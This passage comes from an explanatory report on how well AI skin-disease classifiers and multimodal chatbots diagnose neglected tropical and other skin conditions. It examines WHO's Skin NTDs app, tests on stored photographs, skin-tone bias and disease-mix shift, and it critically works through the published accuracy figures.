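WHO Foundation's account describes a second patient, a Kenyan farmer called Susan, who had been to several hospitals about spots on her face. She took a three-hour bus ride to another, where the doctor was unsure and asked her to come back the next morning. A health worker then photographed her forehead and cheek with the app, which suggested acne and folliculitis (inflamed hair follicles) both times. She went home with a cream and antibiotics, pleased that her treatment was based on a result rather than a doctor's guess. The app spared her more journeys if it was right but probably ended her search for the correct diagnosis if it was wrong, and the account does not follow her far enough to tell which happened. The second photograph added little reassurance, because a program that misdiagnoses a rash on the forehead is likely to misdiagnose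 the same rash on the cheek.

Software should be compared with other ways of improving care, as well as with current care. A ministry with money for one project could spend it on training and teledermatology instead, as the Malian pilot did, and has to ask which would do more. Either way, a clinic can protect patients cheaply by setting a time limit on every diagnosis. Sondermann and colleagues recommend a biopsy for any foot wound that shows no sign of healing after eight weeks of proper treatment. A health worker can do the same for any diagnosis the program gives, by telling the patient when the skin should look better and to come back if it doesn't.

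## Tests on stored photographs

The tables in the last section used assumed values for sensitivity and specificity. Most measured values for skin classifiers come from retrospective tests, in which investigators run the program on existing photographs and compare its answers with the diagnoses on file. Such a test is cheap, takes days rather than months and puts no patient at risk, so it is a sensible first check. But the choice of photographs can change the score more than switching to a better program would.

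### The classifier in WHO's app

WHO's Skin NTDs app contains two classifiers. According to *An AI powered app to diagnose skin related neglected diseases*, a news page from the Open University of Catalonia, Universal Doctor developed the one for 12 neglected skin diseases and Belle.ai produced the one for 24 common conditions.

Sall, Jockers and colleagues (2025) describe how the two work together in *Potential of the World Health Organization's Skin NTDs App*. A health worker first sends the photograph to the broad screener, which lists the 24 common conditions plus one entry for skin NTDs as a group. If that entry comes up, the worker sends the photograph to the second classifier, which suggests the particular disease. Errors from the two steps accumulate. If the screener recognised 90% of leprosy photographs as a skin NTD, and the second classifier listed leprosy for 85% of those, only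 76.5% of the leprosy photographs would be correctly identified.

A worker can avoid this loss by sending every photograph to both classifiers, as *Frontline Health Workers' Perspectives* (Quilter, Nyangacha and colleagues, 2026) describes for Kenya. However, the NTD classifier always returns names from its list of 12, even when none of them fits, so a child with ordinary eczema gets a list of tropical diseases as well. The app marks each suggestion as low, medium or high confidence, which gives the worker some warning.

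Quilter and colleagues report that the developers trained the network on 5,760 photographs of skin NTDs, 16,577 of other skin conditions, 2,469 of healthy skin and 50,000 pictures that do not show skin. They also say that about 70% of the images show dark skin. This can't be 70% of all the images, because most show no skin, and it is probably not 70% of the skin photographs either. Even if all the NTD and healthy-skin photographs showed dark skin, more than half of the photographs of other conditions would have to show it too, which would be unusual. The figure may therefore describe the NTD photographs alone. In that case, dark skin would be associated with tropical disease in the training data, and a network could learn to use skin colour as a clue to disease, just as it could use a green hospital wall.

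Pons, Romero-Lopez and colleagues (2026) report the developers' own results in *The World Health Organization Skin Neglected Tropical Diseases App*. The NTD classifier is a DenseNet-121, a widely used image network. In internal evaluations, its top-5 sensitivity was 99.8% across all diseases, and its top-1 accuracy was above 75% for most. Precision (the positive predictive value within the test set) was lower for some diseases with few photographs, such as the fungal infections sporotrichosis and chromoblastomycosis.

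The 99.8% top-5 accuracy is less impressive than it looks. With 12 diseases on the list, five names drawn at random would include the right one 42% of the time, and a program that could always rule out seven of the 11 wrong diseases would score 100%. The top-1 figure is more informative, because a random guess would be right only 8% of the time. An internal evaluation also uses photographs from the developers' own collection, which tend to come from the same cameras and clinics as the training photographs and to be framed in similar ways. Pons and colleagues call for external validation, which would test the program on photographs from elsewhere.

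### An outside test on leprosy

In *Independent assessment of the WHO Skin Neglected Tropical Diseases application*, Deps and colleagues tested the desktop version of the classifier on 439 photographs of patients with confirmed leprosy, dating from 1996 to 2024. They excluded 16 photographs that failed with processing errors. Leprosy was among the top five suggestions for 84.9% of the remaining 423.

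Top-5 sensitivity for leprosy was 87.2% on the 367 photographs of classical lesions and 69.6% on the 56 photographs of atypical disease or of reactions. Reactions are bouts of inflammation that cause much of the nerve damage in leprosy, so the classifier did worse on some of the patients who most need prompt treatment. With only 56 photographs, the true sensitivity for this second group could be anywhere from about 57% to 80%, and the uncertainty is greater still because some patients contributed several photographs. Even so, the difference between the groups is probably real.

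The 16 missing photographs matter more than their number suggests. The reported percentages correspond to 320 successes among the classical lesions and 39 among the others, or 359 in all. Out of 423 this is 84.9%. In a clinic, though, a patient whose photograph the program cannot process gets no diagnosis from it, so it is fairer to count those 16 as failures:

$$\frac{359}{423} = 84.9\% \qquad \frac{359}{439} = 81.8\%$$

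Counting the 16 patients whose photographs were unusable raises the number without a correct suggestion from 64 to 80, an increase of a quarter. If a second attempt would have worked for some of them, the true number is between 64 and 80. Readers can work out the same range for any test that drops unusable photographs, provided they know how many were dropped.

Deps and colleagues also noticed that the classifier gave different answers for similar-looking lesions on the same patient. A health worker who takes only one photograph would not see this inconsistency. A second photograph with a conflicting answer would at least show that the program is unreliable for that patient.

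Every photograph in the test showed leprosy, so the test could not measure specificity. A program that put leprosy in its top five for every picture, including pictures of ringworm and healthy skin, would have scored 100%. This matters in practice for the WHO classifier because it always fills its list. If it named all 12 diseases equally often for patients who have none of them, leprosy would appear in the top five for 42% of those patients. The true share could be much lower or higher. With a false-alarm rate like that, about one in 250 leprosy suggestions would be correct in the clinic from the last section, where 0.2% of patients have the disease. An earlier version of the paper, *Independent Assessment of the WHO Skin NTDs App*, had the subtitle "A Suitable Tool for Leprosy Detection", which the published version rightly dropped.

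In Amazonian clinics, the app tested in *Feasibility study of an AI-powered mobile app to support cutaneous leishmaniasis diagnosis* (Okita, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) detected 92% of leishmaniasis sores, but it also flagged 65% of the sores with another cause as leishmaniasis.

Archives of confirmed cases also leave out patients whose leprosy was missed, because a photograph is included only after someone has suspected the disease and confirmed it. The software is supposed to help these missing patients, such as those whom clinics sent home with antifungal cream. If their lesions look less typical than the ones in the archive, sensitivity among them will be lower than 82%, and may be nearer to the 70% that Deps and colleagues found for unusual presentations.

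### How the list of diseases sets the score

Two West African projects show how much a score depends on the diseases in the test. *Deep learning for AI-based diagnosis of skin-related neglected tropical diseases* (Yotsu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier one, which is now mainly of historical interest. The team collected 1,709 photographs of 506 patients in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, all with Fitzpatrick skin type IV or darker. Each patient had one of five neglected tropical diseases of the skin: Buruli ulcer, leprosy, mycetoma, scabies or yaws. Nurses and community health workers had taken the photographs on tablets in rural clinics, so the pictures resemble those a real user would take.

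For most patients, two dermatologists independently made the reference diagnosis from the photographs and a history, and a third settled disagreements. A dermatologist saw some patients in person. Laboratory tests confirmed the diagnosis in 97 of the 200 patients with Buruli ulcer and 62 of the 149 with yaws.

Yotsu and colleagues trained two standard networks on photographs of some of the patients and tested them on photographs of the rest. The better network, ResNet-50, gave the correct diagnosis as its first choice 78.6% of the time after training on 30% of the patients, and 84.6% of the time after training on 70%. A program that always answered "Buruli ulcer" would have been correct about 46% of the time, because that share of the photographs showed the disease.

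Overall accuracy hides large differences between diseases. *Molecular diagnostics for cutaneous leishmaniasis*, a 2026 review, describes one of these experiments, in which the network was about 80% accurate overall. It recognised 88% of Buruli ulcer and scabies photographs, but labelled 64% of the leprosy photographs as scabies and 41% of the mycetoma photographs as Buruli ulcer. The test set had only 19 patients with leprosy and five with mycetoma, so these error rates are imprecise. The mistakes are still worrying, because a patient whose leprosy was mistaken for scabies would go home with a scabies cream.

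In the same experiment, Yotsu and colleagues tested whether better labels help. They trained one network on 50 patients whom doctors had diagnosed with Buruli ulcer by examination, and another on 50 with laboratory-confirmed disease. Both networks used the same photographs of the other four diseases. On the same test set, the first network was 77% accurate and the second 80%. Yotsu and colleagues conclude that experienced clinicians diagnose Buruli ulcer fairly reliably by eye. But the test set also used clinical diagnoses, so some of the second network's correct answers may have been counted as wrong.

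The later project, *eSkinHealth* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), started from the same fieldwork and released a dataset of 5,623 photographs from 1,639 cases in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, covering 47 skin diseases. The photographs were taken with the same kind of tablet, and dermatologists diagnosed the cases in the same way. Wang and colleagues then trained several networks on half of the cases to tell apart the 24 diseases with the most photographs, and tested them on the other half.

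ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 84.6% on five diseases to 54.2% on 24. The smaller share of patients used for training explains little of this, because accuracy in the five-disease study was still 82.2% when half the patients were used for training. Most of the 30-point fall probably comes from the longer list of diseases, which included more lookalikes and more diseases with only a few photographs each. Clinics see more than 24 diseases, so the lower figure is the better guide to the accuracy a health worker could expect from a single answer.

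PanDerm scored highest in the comparison, at 61.7%. It is a foundation model, a large network that developers first train on a very broad collection (here more than two million skin images) and then adapt to particular tasks. Replacing an older network with this much stronger one raised the score by 7.5 points, a quarter of the drop caused by the longer list.

Wang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each disease. If a test has 90 photographs of scabies and 10 of leprosy, a program that always answers "scabies" has an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the average of 100% and 0%. PanDerm's balanced accuracy on the 24 diseases was 42.1%, almost 20 points below its plain accuracy, so it did much worse on the rarer diseases than on the common ones. All these figures are based only on the program's first answer, so top-3 or top-5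 accuracy would be higher.

Programs do badly on rare diseases partly because there are so few photographs to train on. The 2023 study, for example, found only 12 patients with mycetoma across six health districts. When Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier with one photograph per disease, it got 24.6% right. Sixteen photographs per disease raised this to 36.5%, and the full training set to 58.0%. More photographs may come from SkincAIr, a project described in King's College London's *New AI powered app aims to improve tropical skin disease detection*. The project's partners plan to build a public collection of skin NTD images and deploy a program in Kenya, Senegal, Ethiopia, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

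Accuracy can also be very high when a program has only a few diseases to choose from. *Harmonized Dual Deep Learning Architectures for Image-Based Diagnostics* (Minyilu, 2026) reports 96.6% accuracy on photographs from a rural district in south-western Ethiopia. The dataset had 955 photographs of scabies, 474 of tungiasis (sand fleas that burrow into the skin) and 66 of podoconiosis (swelling caused by long contact with irritant soil). It had no photographs of other diseases or of healthy skin. A program that always answered "scabies" would have been right 64% of the time. Tungiasis usually affects the feet and podoconiosis the lower legs, so a program could also do quite well by recognising the body part. The result shows that a program can separate these three conditions, which a trained health worker can usually do without help.

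Repeated photographs of the same lesion can also inflate scores. *Special Issue "Leishmaniasis"*, an editorial, describes a Brazilian program that distinguished leishmaniasis from 26 other skin diseases with 95% accuracy on 2,458 photographs, with up to 10 of each lesion. If one photograph of a sore is in the training set and another is in the test set, the network can succeed by recognising that particular sore. Yotsu and colleagues avoided this by keeping all of each patient's photographs in the same set, as did Wang and colleagues. Even without such overlap, ten photographs of one sore provide far less information than photographs of ten sores, so the margin of error is wider than it would be if every photograph showed a different sore.

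### A commercial app on Ugandan photographs

Diagnostic programs can do very badly when outsiders test them. Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues (2023), in *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda*, tested Skin Image Search, an online program from the teledermatology company First Derm that suggests five diagnoses from a list of 33. The company had trained it on 63,237 photographs, of which an estimated 5–10% showed black skin. According to the company, the program ranked the right diagnosis first in 31.6% of cases and included it among the five in 69.9%.

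The Ugandan photographs came from patients who had contacted a telehealth company in Kampala in early 2018. All the patients had Fitzpatrick skin type VI. Kamulegeya and colleagues excluded 50 of the 173 photographs because they were blurred, badly framed, marked with a pen or partly covered by a dressing. The right diagnosis was listed first for 8.9% of the other 123 photographs and was among the five listed for 17% (21 photographs).

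Fungal infections were the largest group, with 33 photographs, and the program got none of them right. This accounts for only part of the shortfall, because without them the top-5 score would have been 21 of 90, or 23%, still a third of the company's figure. Kamulegeya and colleagues report 80% success for dermatitis, but this cannot refer to all 20 photographs they group under that name, because 80% of 20 is 16 and the program gave fewer than 16 correct first answers in the whole test.

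The reference diagnosis was the majority opinion of three general practitioners, not dermatologists. General practitioners confuse ringworm with eczema often enough that some of the errors counted against the program may have been theirs. The three are unlikely to have been wrong about all 33 fungal infections, however, and the program would probably still have done poorly against a perfect reference.

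Kamulegeya and colleagues blame the low accuracy on the shortage of dark skin in the training photographs. That may well explain much of it, but the Ugandan patients also had different diseases from the company's usual customers, including burns and chickenpox, and the test had no light-skinned patients with the same diseases for comparison. The figure should be taken as a result for one old program. Still, it shows that a program with 70% accuracy in its developer's tests can have 17% when someone else tests it. A clinic that relied on the company's figure would have had no way to know this.

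### Against doctors

These percentages are easier to interpret alongside doctors' scores on the same photographs. The largest recent comparison is a French-led study by Julien Anriot and colleagues in JAMA Dermatology, summarised in EMJ's *Experts Outperform AI in Real-World Skin Cancer Detection*. The study used 1,117 cases meant to reflect everyday practice, including rare and atypical ones. Each of 652 doctors assessed 100 randomly selected cases, and the study also tested three AI programs on the cases.

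Dermatologists with more than ten years of experience were right in 74.2% of cases. PanDerm, the foundation model that did best on the West African photographs, was right in 72.2%, about the same as doctors with three to ten years of experience. Doctors with less than three years were right in 68.2%. A second version of PanDerm, which combined several kinds of input, scored 66.3%, so additional inputs don't always improve accuracy. An older network was right in 56.7%.

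Baranwal (2026), in *AI Matches Mid-Level Clinicians in Skin Lesion Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, gives the average for all the doctors as 65.9%, which is oddly lower than the figure for the least experienced group. The two averages must cover different sets of doctors or sessions, so the four-point lead over beginners is only approximate. The 15-point gain from the older network to PanDerm, measured on the same cases, is more reliable. It suggests that tests of older networks, including the Ugandan one, understate what a current program could do.

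The diseases and doctors in the study differ from those in a rural clinic. The cases were possible skin cancers and included dermoscopic images, which require a lighted magnifier that few such clinics own. Even the "inexperienced" doctors had some experience in dermatology. A nurse with a three-day course would probably score lower than they did, which would increase the program's advantage, but the program might also score lower on phone photographs of scabies and leprosy. It is impossible to tell from these results which effect is greater. Testing on images also puts people at a disadvantage, because a nurse in a clinic can examine the patient.

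### General-purpose models

Many health workers already have a chatbot on their phones that accepts photographs. These chatbots use multimodal models, which take in text and images together. If they could read skin photographs well, health workers would not need a special app.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, tested five multimodal LLMs at Yale. One was GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, and MedGemma-4B was the best of these. The team tested the models on three public image collections and on 5,811 cases in which hospital staff had sent photographs to a dermatologist for advice. For the hospital cases, the dermatologist's diagnosis served as the reference. The table gives top-3 accuracy.

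| Photographs | GPT-4.1 | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DermNet (public) | 42.3% | 26.6% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (public) | 32.4% | 20.0% |
| SCIN (public) | 48.6% | 39.5% |
| Hospital cases, photographs alone | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| Hospital cases, with the referring clinician's note | 38.9% | 28.8% |

Both models did worse on the hospital photographs than on any public collection. This was partly because the mix of diseases was different, with severe conditions making up 44% of the hospital cases and about 19% of those in the public collections. Adding the clinician's note raised GPT-4.1's score by 14 points, but it also turned many right answers wrong. When the note did not suggest a diagnosis, adding it corrected 21.5% of the cases that GPT-4.1 had got wrong from the photograph alone, but introduced errors in 32.8% of those it had got right. The total rose only because the model had originally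 got three times as many cases wrong as right.

GPT-4.1 reached 46.6% with notes that suggested a diagnosis, against 32.2% with notes that didn't. Some of this gain came from clinicians having already written the correct diagnosis in the notes. Health workers on Sumba disagreed with the dermatologist in over 40% of the cases they sent, and a model that tends to repeat their guess would wrongly confirm it in many of those cases.

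Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify severe cases, which is necessary for sorting a queue. From photographs alone, GPT-4.1 recognised 36% of severe cases and MedGemma-4B 46%. With notes, the better models recognised roughly 55–72%, so a queue sorted this way would still leave a quarter or more of the severe cases waiting with the mild ones.

Newer models do better, but not on every kind of skin. In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026 on 656 photographs from Stanford clinics. Biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis, so this test has the most reliable reference diagnoses of any in this section. Top-3 accuracy was 45.4% for ChatGPT and 53.5% for Gemini. The photographs are public, so either model may have been trained on some of them, which would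 inflate its score.

Both models scored much lower on skin cancers in the darkest skin than in the lightest. Bhagwat and colleagues gave three points when a model listed the right diagnosis first, two when it came second, one when it came third and none otherwise. Gemini averaged 2.10 points on cancers in the lightest skin (types I and II) and 0.65 in the darkest (types V and VI), while ChatGPT averaged 1.37 and 0.69. A gap as large as Gemini's is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 48 cancers in the darkest group, but the kinds of cancer may have differed between the groups. On harmless growths, neither model did clearly worse in the darkest group than in the lightest.

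Telling the models the patient's skin type did not help. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed, and ChatGPT seemed to miss a few more cancers when the skin type it was given was badly wrong (light skin described as very dark, or the reverse).

This test did include people without cancer, so it could measure specificity. ChatGPT named a cancer among its three suggestions for 57.5% of the harmless growths, and Gemini did so for 77.1%. ChatGPT named no cancer for 33% of the actual cancers, and Gemini named none for 19%. Since doctors had found every growth suspicious enough to biopsy, false alarms might be rarer among ordinary patients. But at the rate in this test, a clinic that referred everyone for whom Gemini mentioned cancer would refer most people with harmless growths.

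Other tests had similar results. *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 reached best accuracies of about 50–75% on 772 images of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer in light-skinned people, and conditions that resemble it. In that experiment, *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude in clinical and dermoscopic image analysis*, the investigators typed a single casual question, as a member of the public might. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) found that SkinGPT-4, a model built for skin disease, did worse on darker skin even for common conditions such as eczema and psoriasis.

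There is less evidence on West African photographs. Wang and colleagues tested two older general models, CLIP and SigLIP, which match pictures to written labels. Without training on the dataset, they got 18.2% and 18.7% right. PanDerm got 61.7% right, but the comparison favours it because it had been trained on photographs from the same clinics. Wang and colleagues also used o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write descriptions of the pictures. A dermatologist checked a sample and gave about 84% of the descriptions at least three out of five for accuracy. In one of the failures, o1 described the white powder of a traditional medicine as pale scaling of the skin.

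On present evidence, a dedicated classifier trained on local photographs is the safer choice for a known list of local diseases. Bhagwat and colleagues cite a 1,000-case comparison in which specialised networks beat GPT-4o, a general model, on most measures. This advantage may not last, because general models have improved quickly and companies have already replaced the ones in these tests. A ministry considering a newer model can repeat the Stanford test in a few days, but it would learn more by testing the model on a few hundred photographs of its own patients.

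### What the diagnosis on file is worth

Biopsies established the diagnoses in the Stanford cases, but doctors diagnosed most of the West African cases and all of the Ugandan ones from photographs, sometimes with a short patient history. When a program repeats one of those doctors' mistakes, its answer is scored as correct.

Suppose a panel diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly and a program agrees with the panel on 90. If the program disagrees only on patients the panel misdiagnosed, and is right about all ten, its true accuracy is 90%. If it repeats all 20 of the panel's mistakes and disagrees only where the panel was right, its true accuracy is 70%. The measured accuracy is 90% in both cases, because the test counts agreement with the panel as correct. The lower figure is more plausible when the error comes from the picture itself, as with many of the yaws-like sores in the three-country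 survey.

Even if every stored photograph had a correct diagnosis attached, testing the program on them would not show how much it adds to the care patients already get. Among 100 people with leprosy, for example, a health worker alone might recognise 60, and the program might list leprosy for 85. If those 85 include all 60 whom the worker would recognise, the program can help at most 25 more patients. If the worker would have recognised all 15 whom the program misses, it can help up to 40. To reach either number, the worker must choose leprosy whenever it appears in the program's list of five, and never abandon a correct diagnosis because the program left it out. Stored photographs don't show what a health worker would have decided, so a retrospective test cannot narrow this range, however many photographs it uses.

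## Why accuracy falls in a new place, and what restores it

Programs often score much lower in outside tests than their developers reported, as happened in the Ugandan test. The usual cause is distribution shift, which means that the patients or images differ from those the developers used for training. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 international skin-cancer contest had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on familiar benchmark images and 58.8% on images chosen to resemble ordinary clinical work.

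Patients at a rural African clinic differ from those in a typical training collection in at least two ways: they have darker skin and different diseases. If a program misdiagnoses eczema on a dark-skinned child, the cause may be the child's skin colour, or it may be that the training collection had too few images of eczema on skin of any colour. The cause affects what a funder should pay for. Photographs of melanoma on dark skin would help if skin colour is the main problem, but if the main problem is the disease mix, they would do little for a clinic that sees many cases of scabies and ringworm.

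### Too few photographs of dark skin

Inflammation that looks red on light skin often looks purple, brown or grey on skin of types V and VI (Attia and Mukherjee, *CAMEO*, 2026). A network that learned to link inflammation with red pixels from images of light skin may miss a grey-brown patch. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a 2024 review, reports that most public image collections show mainly fair skin or don't record skin type. It also describes a program trained mainly on East Asian patients that did poorly on white Americans, so the problem may be skin unlike that in the training images rather than dark skin itself.

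The best-known evidence is *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), in which Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled the Diverse Dermatology Images set (DDI), 656 photographs of biopsied growths from Stanford. For each growth on dark skin (type V or VI), they looked for one with the same diagnosis on light skin (type I or II), in a patient of the same sex and similar age. This gave 207 photographs of dark skin, including 48 cancers, and 208 of light skin, including 49 cancers.

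The table shows how well three programs told cancers from harmless growths. It gives each program's AUROC, which is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen harmless growth. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect program would get 1.

| Program | Earlier reported result | DDI, light skin | DDI, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
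| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All three models did worse on dark skin. At the cut-off set on its original data, DeepDerm caught 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. A lower cut-off would have caught more of the cancers on dark skin, but with an AUROC of 0.50 there, DeepDerm would have flagged harmless growths as often as cancers.

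The scores also fell steeply on light skin. DeepDerm's score fell by 0.27 between its original test and the light-skinned Stanford patients, and by another 0.11 between light and dark skin. The other two programs' scores also fell more with the move to Stanford than with the change of skin colour. This was partly because DDI includes uncommon growths that the training collections mostly lacked. Excluding them raised the overall scores by 0.04 to 0.09 and eliminated ModelDerm's gap between light and dark skin, but the other two programs still had one. The growths in DDI were also hard cases, since each had worried a doctor enough to biopsy it.

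Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000, continuing their training with photographs from DDI. On dark skin, DeepDerm's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.74 and HAM 10000's from 0.57 to 0.77, slightly above their new scores on light skin. This is good evidence that programs can learn to read dark skin if they are trained on photographs of it. But the new photographs also introduced Stanford's uncommon growths and its style of photography, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the skin colours in them.

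Dermatologists also missed more cancers on dark skin. Three of them judged the photographs by eye, and by majority vote they identified 72% of cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. Developers who use such judgements as training labels therefore give their programs more wrong labels for dark skin.

Later studies also found a gap between skin types, though not always in the same direction. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled six studies and found an AUROC of 0.89 for skin types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI. Their method allowed them to infer skin type from a study's country, so some of the gap may reflect differences between countries' clinics. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) compares three models on 3,333 photographs of ten common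 conditions. MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med did worst on type VI, scoring 28.1% and 9.8%. SkinGPT-R1, which its developers designed to be fair across skin tones, did worst on type I, scoring 41.4%.

### An unfamiliar disease mix

The rival explanation is that programs fail on diseases they had little chance to learn. A cancer archive contains almost no scabies or ringworm, so training on it does little to teach a network to recognize a mite's burrow or a scaly ring. Even a disease on the program's list will tend to get low scores if it was rare in training, because low scores for it were correct on most of the training images.

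Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) give the strongest evidence for this view in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*. Google funded the study and developed the program, which takes up to six photographs and the answers to 25 questions, such as whether the rash itches, and scores 419 conditions. The researchers trained it on 41,290 cases and tested it on 2,500 new ones from 22 clinics around San Francisco. Top-3 accuracy was 73.6% on clinicians' photographs and 70.7% on patients' own.

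The investigators found that errors were associated with several categories of disease, but not with age, sex or skin type. Stanford's patients had more infections, such as ringworm and shingles, and less acne, eczema and psoriasis than the training cases.

They then drew 500 cases from each group of photographs so that the disease mix matched the training set. Accuracy rose by 10.0 percentage points to 83.6% on clinicians' photographs, and by 8.4 points to 79.1% on patients' own. The program was the same, and the photographs came from the same clinics. Stanford's dermatologists did about as well on the resampled cases as on the full set, which suggests that the resampled cases were not simply easier.

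The finding on skin type is much weaker. Only 63 patients had type V or VI skin, and skin type was not recorded for another 536. On clinicians' photographs, the program was right for 62% of the darkest group and 67% of the lightest. The darkest group had just 53 patients, so its true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 74%, and a substantial gap could easily have gone undetected.

In the 2024 preprint, Rikhye and colleagues also ran the test in the opposite direction. They resampled cases from the program's usual sources, on which it scored 82.6%, to match Stanford's disease mix. If the mix explained the whole fall, accuracy should have dropped to about 72%, but it dropped only to 78.9%. The matching used broad categories of disease, so the infections at Stanford may have differed from those in the resampled cases, which could explain the rest of the fall. If not, the rest must come from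 something else, such as the patients or the way staff took photographs. On these results, the disease mix explains at least about a third of the fall and perhaps all of it.

### Both changes in one experiment

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on the same four networks. One was a ResNet-50 they had trained on skin-cancer images. Two others, DermLIP and MONET, are foundation models built from skin images and accompanying text. The fourth, DINOv3, was trained on everyday photographs and had no special training in dermatology.

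They froze each network (left its weights unchanged) and removed its final layer, so that it converted each photograph into a list of 512 to 2,048 numbers, called features. For each collection of photographs, they trained a simple classifier on the features from 70% of the patients and tested it on the rest. Because this classifier had labels for the new diseases, a network's score depended on whether its features separated eczema, for example, from other conditions, even if "eczema" was not on its original list.

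They used three collections. The first, made by combining two cancer archives, provided 35,346 images of eight kinds of growth. The second, SCIN, provided 6,517 photographs, mostly of conditions other than growths, which they sorted into seven broad categories such as "inflammatory" and "infectious". They used the third, DDI, to compare accuracy across skin colours in telling cancers from harmless growths. The table gives balanced accuracy, and its last column gives the difference between the skin-type groups with the best and worst results.

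| Network | Cancer archives | SCIN | Skin-type gap on DDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-trained ResNet-50 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The cancer-trained network's score fell from 0.62 to 0.21; guessing among seven categories would score 0.14. DINOv3, which had no dermatology training, did better on SCIN, so training on cancer alone seems to have discarded information needed to recognize other diseases. Scores differed by 0.10 to 0.18 across skin types, with the cancer-trained network doing worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest.

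In a second check, which did not involve training a classifier, Kunwor and colleagues found the ten photographs with features most similar to each photograph's and counted how many shared its label. With the cancer-trained network, the share of matching labels was 42 percentage points above chance in the cancer archives. On SCIN, the share was 23 points above chance with DermLIP but only 6 with the cancer-trained network, whose features for a rash were about as similar to those for an unrelated condition as to those for another rash of the same kind.

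Kunwor and colleagues conclude that the disease mix matters more than skin tone. That is probably right for programs trained on cancer, but the experiment can't show how much more. Scores on the two tasks aren't directly comparable, because guessing scores 0.14 on SCIN and 0.50 on a yes-or-no question. The cancer-trained network lost about 86% of its lead over guessing when it moved to SCIN. If a yes-or-no program scored 0.70 for one skin type and 0.56 for another, the gap would be only 0.14, but its lead over guessing would be 70% smaller for the second type.

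The skin-type groups were also small, with 55 to 77 test photographs each. If about 15 in each group were cancers, chance alone would typically produce a gap of roughly 0.12 between the best and worst of three groups. The true gap could therefore be close to zero or twice the measured gap. The cancer archives are mostly dermoscopic images, while SCIN is mostly ordinary photographs, so the difference in image type may explain part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.21. SCIN and DDI both come from the United States, and Kunwor and colleagues say their conclusions about poorer settings are only inferences.

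Unfamiliar diseases are probably the larger problem for a cancer-trained program in a rural clinic, and training it on more photographs of melanoma on dark skin would not solve that. Skin colour could be the larger problem if the program already covers the local diseases. Investigators would need many patients with the same common disease and different skin colours to find out, and none of these studies had them. A clinic doesn't have to wait for the answer, because photographs of its own patients show both the diseases and the skin colours the program needs to handle.

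### Why skin colour is hard to measure

Studies of skin colour depend on sorting patients correctly, which is difficult. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, notes that Fitzpatrick type was never meant as a general scale of skin tone, and that researchers have questioned whether people apply it consistently. Most photographs also have no skin-type label; in the datasets covered by the 2024 melanoma review, only 2.1% of images had one.

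Researchers therefore often estimate skin colour from the photograph. The usual measure is the Individual Typology Angle (ITA), which software calculates from the healthy skin around a lesion:

$$\text{ITA} = \frac{180}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)$$

Here $L^*$ is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and $b^*$ is how yellow the skin is. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (Shabu, Ansari and Aslam, 2026) counts an angle of 41 to 55 degrees as type II and one between −30 and 10 as type V. A patient's arm with a lightness of 70 and a yellowness of 15 in good light has an angle of 53 degrees, which makes it type II. If the patient moves into shade and the lightness falls to 50, the angle becomes zero and the same arm counts as type V.

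Attia and Mukherjee encountered this problem when they tried to sort cancer images by ITA. They checked the images that the software had classified as dark and found that many were dark because of shadows, hair, pigment in the growth or faults in the image. They abandoned the measure and reported no results based on it.

Shabu and colleagues used ITA on 17,728 images from a similar archive and found 1,352 images of type VI but only 55 of type V, the next lightest. These counts look implausible, because a real group of patients is unlikely to have 25 times as many people with the darkest skin as with the second darkest. Many of the 1,352 are probably poorly lit pictures of lighter skin. Comparisons by skin type are more trustworthy when doctors checked the type against notes from a visit, as in DDI.

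### Blur, light and background

Blur removes fine detail such as scale, and poor light changes the colours that a network depends on, but these faults mattered less in the Stanford cases than one might expect. Rikhye and colleagues found only one image fault clearly associated with the program's errors, a large area of clothing or other background in the picture. The program did almost as well on patients' own photographs as on clinicians'. However, the investigators had excluded a few cases that were impossible to diagnose, some because of poor images, and clinics with older phones may have many more of these.

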